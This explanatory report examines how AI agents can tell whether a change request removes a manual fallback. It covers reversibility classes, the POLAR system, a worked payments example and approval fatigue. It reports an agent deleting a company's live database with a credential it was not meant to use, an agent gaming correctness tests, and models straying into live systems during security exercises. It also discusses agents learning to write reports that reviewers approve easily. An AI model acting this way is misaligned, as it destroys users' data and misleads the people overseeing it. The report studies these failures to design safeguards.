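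Proof of a replacement is the easiest of the three for an agent to get wrong. When the agent checks the request to switch off the legacy system, it will find that the AI system has held the same policies and answered the same questions every day for a year. But the AI system can't count as the replacement, because the adjusters are supposed to cover for it when it fails. To avoid this mistake, the agent has to assume that the AI system is down before it looks for a replacement. The replacement must also not share a supplier, network or power supply with the AI system.

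## Classifying actions that cannot be undone

Engineers at a nuclear plant or staff at the FCC can spend weeks on a check like this. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a day, so it needs a faster way to decide which ones to stop and ask about. Several recent systems sort actions by whether anyone can undo them.

### One-way doors

In his letter to Amazon shareholders for 2015, Jeff Bezos called important decisions that are irreversible or nearly so "one-way doors", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016). For an agent, the equivalent is a one-way action, whose effects are impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo.

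Bezos wanted people to take care over one-way doors, but he worried more about too much care over reversible decisions. According to Business Insider, he thought large organisations tend to put both kinds of decision through the same heavy process, which makes the organisations slow and less inventive. In the next year's letter, on Amazon's website, he recommended a lighter process for these "two-way doors".

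By that standard, the request to close the refills queue needs only a light process, since an administrator can reverse all of it. Bezos's successor, Andy Jassy, defined a two-way door more strictly in a later Amazon letter, as one that people can walk back through with few consequences, if any. Closing the queue fails that test if the AI system stops and rebuilding the queue takes two days.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites two earlier studies of a similar problem in AI agents that learn by trial and error. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained agents to reset themselves, so they could avoid situations they could not reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues penalised an agent for actions that cut off states it could otherwise have reached.

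A reachability penalty comes closer than an undo test to detecting fallback removal, because it measures what has become impossible. Once the queue closes, for example, nobody can process refills by hand within four hours. However, the penalty only covers what the agent can still reach, and a fallback depends on what people can do without the agent.

### Five classes for tool calls

Current agents get some information about risk from their tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's developer attach four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If the developer leaves the hints out, the agent's software should assume that the tool can write, destroy things and interact with the outside world.

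The Model Context Protocol's reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns that the hints may not describe a tool faithfully and that software should never rely on hints from an untrusted source. None of the four hints indicates whether an action can be undone. A proposed fifth hint would, to distinguish destructive actions that are reversible, such as moving a file to the trash, from those that are not, such as deleting it permanently.

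Waghmare and Sufi, who work at Two Much Labs in Singapore, propose five classes instead.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
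| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials or availability belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it, as when information reaches outsiders | Never act alone |

A call belongs to the class of its worst effect, and an unrecognised call counts as R4. The class can depend on the call's arguments, since the same database tool can read a table or delete it.

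An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the agent already has the right to put it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Archiving the clerks' help page probably meets all three requirements. Removing the clerks from their access group fails the second if the agent is allowed to remove members but not add them, even if a log lists every name.

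Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers, with help from AI. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4, so more than half of the tools that change anything are in the irreversible class. They then converted the tools' own hints into classes for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. The two classifications differed for 118 tools, and the class based on hints was stricter for 85 and laxer for 33. Ten tools they consider irreversible had hints that marked them as read-only.

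Nobody has established which classification is right. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the original class, and 67 were stricter. The review was not independent because Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI proposed them.

The two sets of ratings agreed least on the restorable class, which covers changes an agent may make without asking. Sufi kept only one of the 31 tools in that class and moved the other 30 to stricter ones. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it. By contrast, Sufi confirmed 30 of the 34 sampled tools in the irreversible class. An agent therefore has better reason to trust this list when it classes a tool as irreversible than when it classes one as restorable.

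Bezos's distinction was meant to spare people from extensive checks on minor decisions, but the five classes did not reduce the number of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack. Their system would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule requiring approval for any action that writes. Both average more than 1.5 requests per run, so either could cause approval fatigue.

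The system did better on attacks. It would have stopped to ask before the harmful action in all 29 runs where hidden instructions had led the agent to do something harmful, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 extra cases came from treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak, which is unrelated to whether a change can be undone.

### When undoing erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some standard ways of undoing actions work. They used a small database and Git, which programmers use to record versions of their files.

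| What happened before the undo | Result of the undo |
|---|---|
| The agent recorded a new version in Git | Everything returned to its earlier state |
| The agent did so while a merge of two versions was pending | The files returned, but Git lost its record of the pending merge |
| A colleague recorded another version after the agent's | Git dropped the colleague's version from the history and kept the agent's |
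| The agent created a database table | The database returned to its earlier state |
| Somebody then added a row to that table | The row disappeared with the table |

In the last case, the database looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would count this as a perfect recovery, even though somebody had lost work.

A safer undo first checks whether anyone has changed the item since the agent acted. In the tests, an undo with this check left the table or the colleague's version alone and passed the decision to a human. For text files, comparing the original, the agent's version and the current version made it possible to remove the agent's edit and keep a colleague's, if the agent and the colleague had changed different paragraphs.

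The same action can also be reversible in one setting and not in another. After closing a browser tab, Waghmare and Sufi recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost the text in a richer editor.

Restoring a deleted fallback is especially likely to erase later work, because nobody may notice the loss for months. If an outage reveals that a hospital has deleted its rota for manual refills, an administrator might restore the whole staffing file from last spring. That would bring back the rota but remove everyone who has joined since then from the file.

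### POLAR's search for a way back

An agent could also work out how to reverse an action before taking it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a system that does this for customer-service agents. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down what would reverse it and what would be lost. When the agent proposes a call, the program checks the current state of the database, looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the call, and scores each step:

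- an exact reversal scores w
- a reversal that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds, and otherwise 0
- a partial reversal scores w × (1 − loss)
- an action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

Here w is a number up to 1 that reflects how confident the person is in the entry. A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. The program refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

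Suppose the hospital's agent proposes the three steps that remove the refills fallback, and somebody has entered these made-up values:

- archive the help page: 1.00
- close the queue: 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855
- remove the fourteen clerks from the access group: 0.90 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81.

The score is 0.81, so POLAR would allow all three. The two days it takes to rebuild the queue affect the score only if the person who set the losses counted the delay. If the agent also planned to email pharmacies about the closure, the score would fall to 0 and POLAR would refuse the plan.

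Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six fairly small or older models on simulated tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains were on the airline tasks, where four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had scored highest without POLAR got worse. One of those two also fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the shop tasks.

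Across all the tests, POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, 52 percent because it found no way to undo the action and 48 percent because the action had an external effect. At the shop, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may have been entitled to request.

The search for reversing steps may not have caused the gains. In a separate test at the airline, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact reversals. The airline's list contained none, so the system refused nearly every change, yet its score rose by 0.087, about as much as the full system's 0.080. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and POLAR does not carry out the reversing steps to see if they work.

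Its list of reversing steps could still help a human reviewer. If the list for the refills request included "an administrator restores fourteen access rights", the reviewer could ask whether an administrator is on duty at weekends.

### Users who change their minds

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study reversibility so that users can change a request while the agent is still working on it. They classify actions as idempotent (which in their scheme means changing nothing), reversible, compensable or irreversible. They mainly argue that the difficulty of accommodating a changed request depends on what the agent has already done. For example, if it has sent an invitation to the wrong venue, a better model or planner cannot unsend it.

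When the request changes, the method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It goes back to just before that action, reverses or compensates for what followed, and makes a new plan. In simulated tasks, this discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when starting from scratch. A model graded the results of the two approaches at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

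Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible) ÷ (number of all available tools).

They treat a low ratio as a sign that decisions will be hard to reverse. But the ratio counts tools rather than calls, so it can be high even if an agent uses its one irreversible tool every few minutes. It is even less suited to detecting the removal of fallbacks. An agent that can only archive and restore pages, close and reopen queues, and add and remove group members could remove every fallback in the hospital and still have a ratio of 1.

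The three schemes classify ordinary actions differently. Zhai and colleagues count sending an email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible because the recipient has read it, and POLAR scores it 0. Zhai and colleagues also have no class for recovery that depends on another person. They would presumably call removing an access right reversible even if the only administrator who can restore it is away until Wednesday.

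They conclude that the way to reduce these costs is to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel an action or leaving irreversible steps until last. In April 2026 a cloud company made such a change a few days too late.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a login did not match. The founder, Crane, describes what followed in a statement posted the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

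The agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a login token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but the token gave full access to the account. With a single call, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database and the backups stored with it. This took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation.

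When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but that guess would explain why the action looked harmless. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested.

PocketOS apparently recovered all its data after about two days, though some news reports describe a permanent loss. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes three months of data as permanently gone, and The Indian Express, in *‘No warning, no confirmation’* (2026), mentions lasting gaps. Both follow a statement Crane wrote when the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday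 that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that the customer has all its data back.

Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up their own. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane and Railway's chief executive agree that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Railway told TechRepublic that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the request.

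The deletion's class depends on who made it and how. If Crane had deleted the volume from Railway's dashboard, he would have had 48 hours to undo it himself. The agent used an older route without that delay, so only Railway could reverse the deletion, which puts it in R3. On Saturday, Crane had good reason to think it was R4. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route.

Even a complete recovery came too late for Saturday's rentals. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. These served as a manual fallback, though probably nobody had listed them as one. Deleting old confirmation emails a month earlier would have looked harmless, but it could have removed part of that fallback.

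The following month, another Railway customer lost a database and did not get the same help. According to *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad, 2026), a command inside the database had erased booking, customer and financial records. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the disaster backup. A reply on the support forum explained that Railway's safeguards covered deleted volumes, but here only the volume's contents had been deleted. An agent relying only on the claim that "Railway can restore deleted data" would have wrongly classified this command as reversible.

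### Undo that expires

Most ways of undoing a deletion have a time limit. Railway's *Backups* says the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. One customer asked Railway to restore a project deleted a few months earlier and received an automated refusal (shkumbin, in *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*).

These limits suit mistakes that people notice quickly. PocketOS's customers noticed within a day because they needed the data every day, but people notice a missing fallback only when the automated system fails or when they run a drill. The table shows how likely a failure is to reveal the loss of the refills queue in time if the hospital's AI system fails once in 500 days on average, as in the manager's 90-day trial.

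| How long the hospital can restore the queue | Chance that a failure reveals the loss in time |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.4% |
| 6 days | 1.2% |
| 27 days | 5.3% |
| 89 days | 16.3% |

Even with the longest period, the hospital would probably discover the loss after the last copy had expired. A drill would reveal the loss earlier, so the hospital should keep deleted parts of a fallback for longer than the interval between drills. If it holds a drill every six months, 89 days is too short. The drill should include restoring the deleted parts. Railway's database guide recommends restoring a backup into a spare database on a schedule, to prove that the backup works and to time the restoration.

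People are harder to keep than files. The fourteen clerks can process 200 refill requests a day, or about 14 each, so the hospital needs 11 of them to handle the 150 urgent ones. While the queue is open, a manager has a reason to replace anyone who leaves. Suppose that nobody does so after it closes, and that 2 percent of the clerks leave each month. The expected number after a year is

14 × 0.98¹² ≈ 10.99,

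which is just below the minimum, before allowing for the skill that the remaining clerks have lost. An administrator can still restore the archived help page in seconds, but the hospital now has to hire and train people before anyone can use it. Closing the queue was reversible on the day it happened and became a one-way action over the following year, although nobody did anything further to it.

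### Undoing a change and keeping a fallback

A change may not count as a fallback removal if people can undo it quickly during an outage. The clerks need one hour to start work and the tolerable outage is four hours, so the fallback stays usable if people can undo the change in less than three hours. In the five-class scheme, an action is restorable if the party that took it can reverse it. But if that party is the agent, and the agent runs on the same service as the failed AI system, nobody may be able to reverse the action during the outage.

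Whether someone can undo a change and whether it removes a fallback are questions that often have different answers. The classes below are judgements based on applying Waghmare and Sufi's definitions to ten typical requests. They assume that the hospital or claims office has no other fallback for the same work.

| Change request | Class today | Is the fallback lost today? | And after a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
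| Archive the help page for manual refills | R1 | No, a clerk can restore it in seconds | Probably, since the software has changed and new staff don't know the page exists |
| Let the AI system approve routine refills without human review | R1 | No, the reviewers are still in practice | Possibly, if they rarely see a case |
| Stop the nightly data transfer to the legacy system | R1 | No, the data is a day old | Yes, and nobody can update it while the main system is down |
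| Cancel this year's drill, with a fixed fee to rebook | R2 | No | Possibly, if a fault has gone unnoticed |
| Remove the fourteen clerks' access rights | R3 | Yes, if restoring them takes more than three hours | Yes, and some clerks have left |
| Delete the unused account that opens a server when the central login fails | R3 | Yes | Yes |
| Make the fourteen clerks redundant | R3 | Yes | Yes, and they have other jobs |
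| Wipe the claims office's legacy system without keeping a copy | R4 | Yes, adjusters can't confirm cover | Yes |
| Email patients a reminder about a clinic | R4 | No | No |
| Erase old test logs without keeping a copy | R4 | No | No |

Under the suggested rules, an agent would have to ask a human before making any of the four changes that immediately remove a fallback. It would ask about three of them because they affect access rights or need other people to reverse them, and about the legacy system because its data is unique. The rules would also stop the agent from sending the reminder or erasing the logs by itself, though neither affects a fallback.

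The agent could make the first three changes without asking, and the damage from them comes later. When someone received a notice that it had archived a page or stopped a data transfer, the change would still be harmless and easy to reverse. To be useful, the notice would have to give the deadline for reversing the change to keep the fallback working. For the data transfer that might be two days away, and for the help page it might be the next software update. Waghmare and Sufi's format already has an optional field for an undo window, but it describes how long a tool can reverse its own effect. Someone would have to work out separately how long the people, data and instructions the fallback needs will last.

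## A test an agent can run before it acts

To tell whether an action removes a fallback, an agent has to check more than whether the action can be undone. It also has to compare what people could do without the automated system before the change with what they could do without it afterward.

The procedure below combines the definition of a fallback removal with fault trees, running records and drills, which engineers and regulators already use for other purposes. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

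1. List everything the action deletes, revokes or reassigns, and any work that people will stop doing because of it.
2. Suppose that the automated system has failed, along with everything that depends on it. That may include the agent.
3. Trace the manual route from the moment of failure to the first finished case, and write down each person, login, tool, document and data source it needs. Do this for the route as it is today and as it would be after the action.
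4. Compare both versions with the tolerable outage and the minimum service, assuming for now that nobody restores anything.
5. If the route fails after the action, look for a substitute that people have tested and that the same failure would not stop.
6. If there is none, estimate how long people would need to restore what the action removed, using only the staff and systems they would have during an outage. Add that time to the start time and compare again.
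7. Add up earlier changes to the same route, measured against a fixed reference, and look for earlier approvals that relied on it.
8. Report the result, the numbers behind it and anything unknown to a person who can reject the request.

The agent can get most of the facts for the trace from the service maps, rotas, access lists and incident records that help people find fallbacks. If a fact is missing, such as how long a login takes to restore, the agent should ask someone who knows rather than guess.

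| Manual route today | Manual route after the action | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Stop and report a fallback removal |
| Works | Works, with a smaller margin | Report a masked removal before acting |
| Fails | Fails | Report that the fallback is already gone, since staff may still count on it |
| Works | Works, with the same margin | Carry on under its usual rules |

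### A request from a payments team

Suppose a company sends 5,000 payments a day for its customers. An AI system checks each payment and releases it to the bank. If the system stops, payments collect in a manual-release queue. Four staff then look up each customer's balance in the old ledger, which still receives current data, and release the payments by hand. About 240 payments in an eight-hour day are urgent, such as wages and house deposits, so the minimum service is 30 urgent payments an hour. The tolerable outage is three hours.

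The payments team asks an agent to close the queue, archive its runbook and revoke the four logins to the old ledger. Nobody has used any of them for 120 days.

In a drill five months ago, staff took 25 minutes to notice the failure and declare an outage, and another 20 to sign in and release the first payment. They then released 11 payments each per hour, or 44 in all, so the current route works based on these figures.

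After the change, nobody can release anything until the company rebuilds the route. An administrator can reopen the queue in 20 minutes, and anyone on the team can restore the runbook in five. But the office that controls access to the ledger takes a full day to issue a login, and longer at a weekend. The three repairs can go on side by side, so the slowest one sets the delay:

25 minutes + 24 hours + 20 minutes ≈ 25 hours.

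Running the test on parts of the request shows where the trouble lies.

| What the team removes | Time to the first payment | Payments per hour | Does the fallback work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 minutes | 44 | Yes |
| The queue and the runbook | 65 minutes | 44 | Yes |
| One login | 45 minutes | 33 | Yes, with little to spare |
| Two logins | 45 minutes | 22 | No |
| Everything in the request | About 25 hours | None until then | No |

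The agent then looks for a substitute. The company has a contract with a second AI provider, but both providers receive customer data through the same gateway, so a fault there would stop both. Two finance managers can also release payments on the bank's website, but each payment needs both of them and takes about five minutes, so they could release about 12 an hour, well below the minimum.

Finally, the agent searches earlier approvals. Until four months ago, payments above £10,000 went through the manual queue. The company's risk committee then raised the limit for automatic release to £1 million, more than any customer ever sends, on condition that the manual queue stayed open. That decision is why the queue is empty. The agent's report might read:

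> This request would remove the manual fallback for releasing payments. If the AI system failed afterwards, staff would need about 25 hours to release the first payment, because the four ledger logins take a day to restore. The limit is 3 hours, and today staff would need about 45 minutes. The second AI provider shares a gateway with the first, and the bank's website can handle only 12 of the 30 urgent payments an hour. The risk committee relied on the manual queue when it raised the automatic limit, so closing the queue needs its consent. Staff released 44 payments an hour in a drill held before the automatic limit went up. They may be slower now, and a new drill would settle this. If the unused logins are a security concern, the access office could lock them and let the duty manager unlock them within 10 minutes.

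A reviewer can check most of this by phoning the access office and the committee's secretary. Locking the logins would also give the payments team most of what it wanted. A warning that said only that the request "may affect resilience" would have given the reviewer nothing specific to check and the team no alternative.

### Removals the test misses, and false alarms

The committee's decision to raise the limit probably did as much damage as the new request would, and the test would have let it through. It deleted nothing. On the day after, the same four people could still have released 44 payments an hour, so a comparison of the route before and after would have shown no difference. But they had been releasing about 40 large payments a day by hand, and now they release none. If their pace has since fallen by more than

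1 − 30 ÷ 44 ≈ 32 percent,

the fallback has already failed. The first step of the procedure would have listed the lost practice, but to predict its effect the agent would need to know how fast this particular skill fades, and few organisations have measured that. The most it could usefully do is ask for a drill some months after the change.

Other losses come from events that the agent is never asked to check. If a manager moves two of the four staff to customer service, the manual rate drops to 22 an hour, but the transfer goes through the personnel department and no one files a change request for the queue. A fallback can also disappear because nobody acts. For example, the supplier of the old ledger may switch it off on 31 December if the company hasn't renewed the contract.

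The agent has to run the test on a schedule as well as on requests to catch such losses. Once a month, it could trace the manual route for each listed fallback, compare it with the last trace, and check for contracts and licences that are about to expire. This would detect the staff transfer within a month if the rota is accurate.

The test also raises false alarms, most predictably over superseded documents. Suppose the agent wants to archive version 3 of the runbook, which the company's continuity plan still links to. The agent follows the link and concludes that staff would lose their instructions, although they have used version 4 for a year. Blocking the archiving would do some harm, since staff could pick up the old version in an outage. The agent can avoid many of these errors by tracing the steps staff followed in the last drill instead of those in the plan.

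### How many of the alerts are right

Fallback removals are presumably rare among change requests, so even a good test will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a company handles 2,000 requests a year and 10 of them remove a fallback. A test that catches 90 percent of removals finds 9. If it also flags 5 percent of the other 1,990 requests, it produces about 100 false alarms, and the share of alerts that are right is

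9 ÷ (9 + 99.5) ≈ 8 percent.

Catching all 10 removals would raise this only to 9 percent. Cutting false alarms helps far more. If the test wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless requests, the share is

9 ÷ (9 + 9.95) ≈ 47 percent.

Two checks in sequence could bring the rate down that far. The agent first checks whether a request touches anything on a list of fallback parts, which takes seconds. If this catches 95 percent of removals and wrongly selects 5 percent of other requests, about 109 requests go on to the full trace. If the trace then catches 95 percent of the removals that reach it and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other requests, the reviewer receives 9 correct alerts and 10 false ones. This works only if the trace uses information that the first check lacks. If both rely on the same outdated continuity plan, the trace will repeat the first check's errors.

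At 15 minutes each, the 108 alerts from the worse test would take a reviewer 27 hours a year. The company should be willing to spend that time if it saves customers from a single day without wages. It is harder to get someone to read the hundredth alert as carefully as the first.

Suppose reviewers stop only half of the real removals flagged to them once they learn that eleven alerts in twelve are wrong, but stop 90 percent when they find that nearly half are right. The company then prevents 4.5 removals a year with the first test and 8.1 with the second. Even a test that caught only 8 of the 10 removals would prevent 7.2, as long as it kept false alarms at 0.5 percent. The reviewers' percentages are invented, but they show why a designer might accept a few more missed removals to get far fewer false alarms.

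### Approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues say that reviewers who approve alerts without checking them properly have approval fatigue. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", much as Bainbridge argued that people who monitor a plant gradually lose the skill to run it. A payments manager who no longer releases payments by hand will find it harder to see why the old ledger matters.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals rewards smooth reports, which are even easier to approve. For fallback removals, the danger is that an agent learns to write "no impact expected" because that wording gets approved. A company can reduce the risk by never scoring the agent on its approval rate.

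Several of their remedies suit this test. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the agent's. In the payments case, they would write down how the company would pay wages if the AI system stopped on payday before opening the agent's report. The agent could also present related actions as one batch. A reviewer who sees the queue, the runbook and the logins together is more likely to recognise that they form a single manual route than one who approves the actions separately on different days.

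Another remedy is to plant known errors, or canaries, and see whether reviewers catch them. Twelve planted removals a year would more than double the number of removals in the example and raise the share of alerts worth stopping from 47 to 67 percent. The company could also use them to measure how attentive its reviewers are, which it can't do reliably with ten real cases a year. It has to make sure that nothing happens if someone approves a planted request.

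Mitchell and colleagues also suggest other measures of attention, such as whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as many. They concede that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees. They also cite early evidence that users dislike tools designed to stop them relying on AI too much. Their paper collects these remedies from research on other kinds of automation and does not test them on agents, so nobody knows how much any of them would improve the reviewer's half of the calculation.

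### Who should check the agent

An agent that runs this test judges whether people could manage without an AI system. If that system runs on the same model as the agent, the agent's mistakes are likely to coincide with the system's failures, which is when people need the manual fallback.

Suppose a fault in the customer database sends wrong balances to both the AI system and the old ledger. The agent checks the ledger against the database, finds that they match, and concludes that the manual route has good data. When the fault eventually stops the AI system, staff turn to a ledger full of wrong balances. The agent's conclusion would have been right in almost any other outage.

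Adding a second agent may not help. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of removals, together they will miss only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they miss the same ones. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers who share the same documents and context judge a change by the same premises. Adding more of these reviewers can make the review more thorough without providing any new information about what people want or how the real system behaves.

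Krentsel and colleagues' main example is an agent that had to make a data store faster. The agent made it six times faster, and the store passed every correctness test, because the agent had it regenerate the test's predictable values instead of storing them. The stated requirements didn't include that a data store must keep what customers put into it. They call this a requirement gap, a difference between the stated requirements and what people want. The test's predictable data was a model gap, a difference between the assumed conditions and the real ones.

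Both gaps can hide a fallback removal. Few companies have a written requirement that staff must be able to pay wages by hand, so an agent that checks a request against the written requirements will find no conflict. If the records wrongly list the access office as restoring logins within an hour, every agent that reads them will conclude that the fallback survives. Krentsel and colleagues support their argument with cases and do not measure how often reviewers share a blind spot. They accept that automated reviewers with different tools catch many ordinary defects.

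The second check needs evidence the agent did not have. Ordinary software can supply some of it, for example by trying the four logins and recording whether they work. One of the four staff can read the trace and point out that the runbook leaves out a step, but a drill is still the best evidence.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before the company's always-on agents, called dots, act. For fallback removals, the usefulness of such a check would depend on what information it uses besides the agent's own account.

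Someone also has to make the decision. Krentsel and colleagues want accountable people to keep authority over consequential decisions, delegate routine ones, and give more attention to changes that are hard to reverse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who oversees an action should not benefit from its approval. That rules out the payments team, which would save the licence fees. The four staff also have a stake, since their jobs may depend on the queue, so they should supply evidence but not decide. The natural choice is the person who would have to explain to customers why their employees were not paid.

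The check also guards against an agent that shapes its reports to make itself hard to replace. A company can set its access system to hold for review any request to revoke a login that is on the fallback list, so the review does not depend on the agent flagging the request.

### What AI developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave. Both documents include general guidance on irreversible actions and human control that is relevant to fallbacks.

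Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic writes that humanity does not need to get everything right in the transition to powerful AI, but does need to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". It asks Claude to give the highest priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, including by stopping a model. That passage concerns control over AI, and applying it to a payments queue is an inference. The two are connected in practice, though, because if only the AI system can pay wages, a manager who has begun to distrust it will hesitate to switch it off.

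Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement in its models rather than give them strict rules. It thinks clear rules make most sense when errors are so costly that people need predictable behaviour, or when a model's judgement may not be robust enough. Both conditions could hold when an agent judges whether people still need a manual alternative to AI, so by Anthropic's reasoning a fixed procedure is easier to defend here than in most of an agent's work.

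OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) asks its models to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones". They should prefer steps they can easily reverse themselves over steps the user would have to reverse, and make a backup or a trial run before doing anything irreversible. The spec also warns that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to confirm everything automatically.

In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back. By that standard, archiving the runbook is good behaviour. OpenAI's examples of side effects include expanding someone's access but not withdrawing it. Because these are only examples, a careful model could still count withdrawing the four logins as a side effect, but the examples would not prompt it to do so.

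OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The rule on side effects has moved from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, where a user can override it explicitly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets the change, but mentions an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

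According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the new edition requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The payments team has specifically permitted the agent to revoke four logins, but it has not agreed to leave wages unpaid for 25 hours, and the people who would go unpaid are outside the team. On a fair reading, the agent should ask first, provided it has worked out that revoking the logins would cause the delay.

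Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a payments example from OpenAI. A user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. General permission for routine work does not cover a case with an unexpected risk. By the same logic, permission to tidy up unused resources would not cover removing the last manual route.

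The new edition also contains a root-level rule on human oversight. Models must cooperate when authorised people want to monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and must not obstruct correction directly or indirectly. An agent that removes the only alternative to an AI system makes that system harder to replace, even if it is only trying to save licence fees. If the rule covered such cases, the payments team could not waive it. But the rule is meant to protect people's control over AI models. Applying it here would stretch it, and OpenAI may not intend that.

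The rule on dependence and its limits both concern individuals. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants its models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. If users have said they want to learn a skill and then ask the model to do the work, it should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose, without lecturing. This protects an accountant who wants to learn the old ledger, but it does little for a company whose staff are losing a skill that none of them has asked to keep.

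Another root-level rule affects anyone who wants to test agents for this behaviour. OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. According to Krentsel and colleagues, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment in three of 141,006 security exercises that Anthropic reviewed. The models entered the live systems of three organisations and treated them as part of the exercise. An agent that believes it is in a test environment has little reason to ask who depends on a queue.

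### Measuring whether agents notice

Written rules do not guarantee that models will follow them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition of its guidelines. *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models with the behaviour documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 2,360 prompts and AI models as judges, and found consistent discrepancies. OpenAI has since built its own tests for the same purpose, described in Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026).

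These tests cover the documents as a whole. Experiments on masked removals by So and colleagues came closer, but they tested acceptance gates and written rules. No published test appears to measure whether an agent notices that a change would leave people unable to take over from an automated system.

A direct test could use pairs of identically worded requests to close an empty queue and revoke unused logins. In the first company, staff have a second manual route that they tested last month. In the second, the queue is part of the only manual route, which the agent can discover only by combining the continuity plan with the access office's opening hours. The test would measure how often the agent objects to the second request but not the first, so that it gets no credit for objecting to both out of caution or approving both without checking.

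The researchers should also record whether the agent still makes the change after noticing the problem, and how close its estimate of the restoration time is to the actual time. They could repeat the requests with an instruction to cut costs by 20 percent, or spread one removal over five small requests. Some cases should involve raising an approval limit or transferring staff, without the agent deleting anything.

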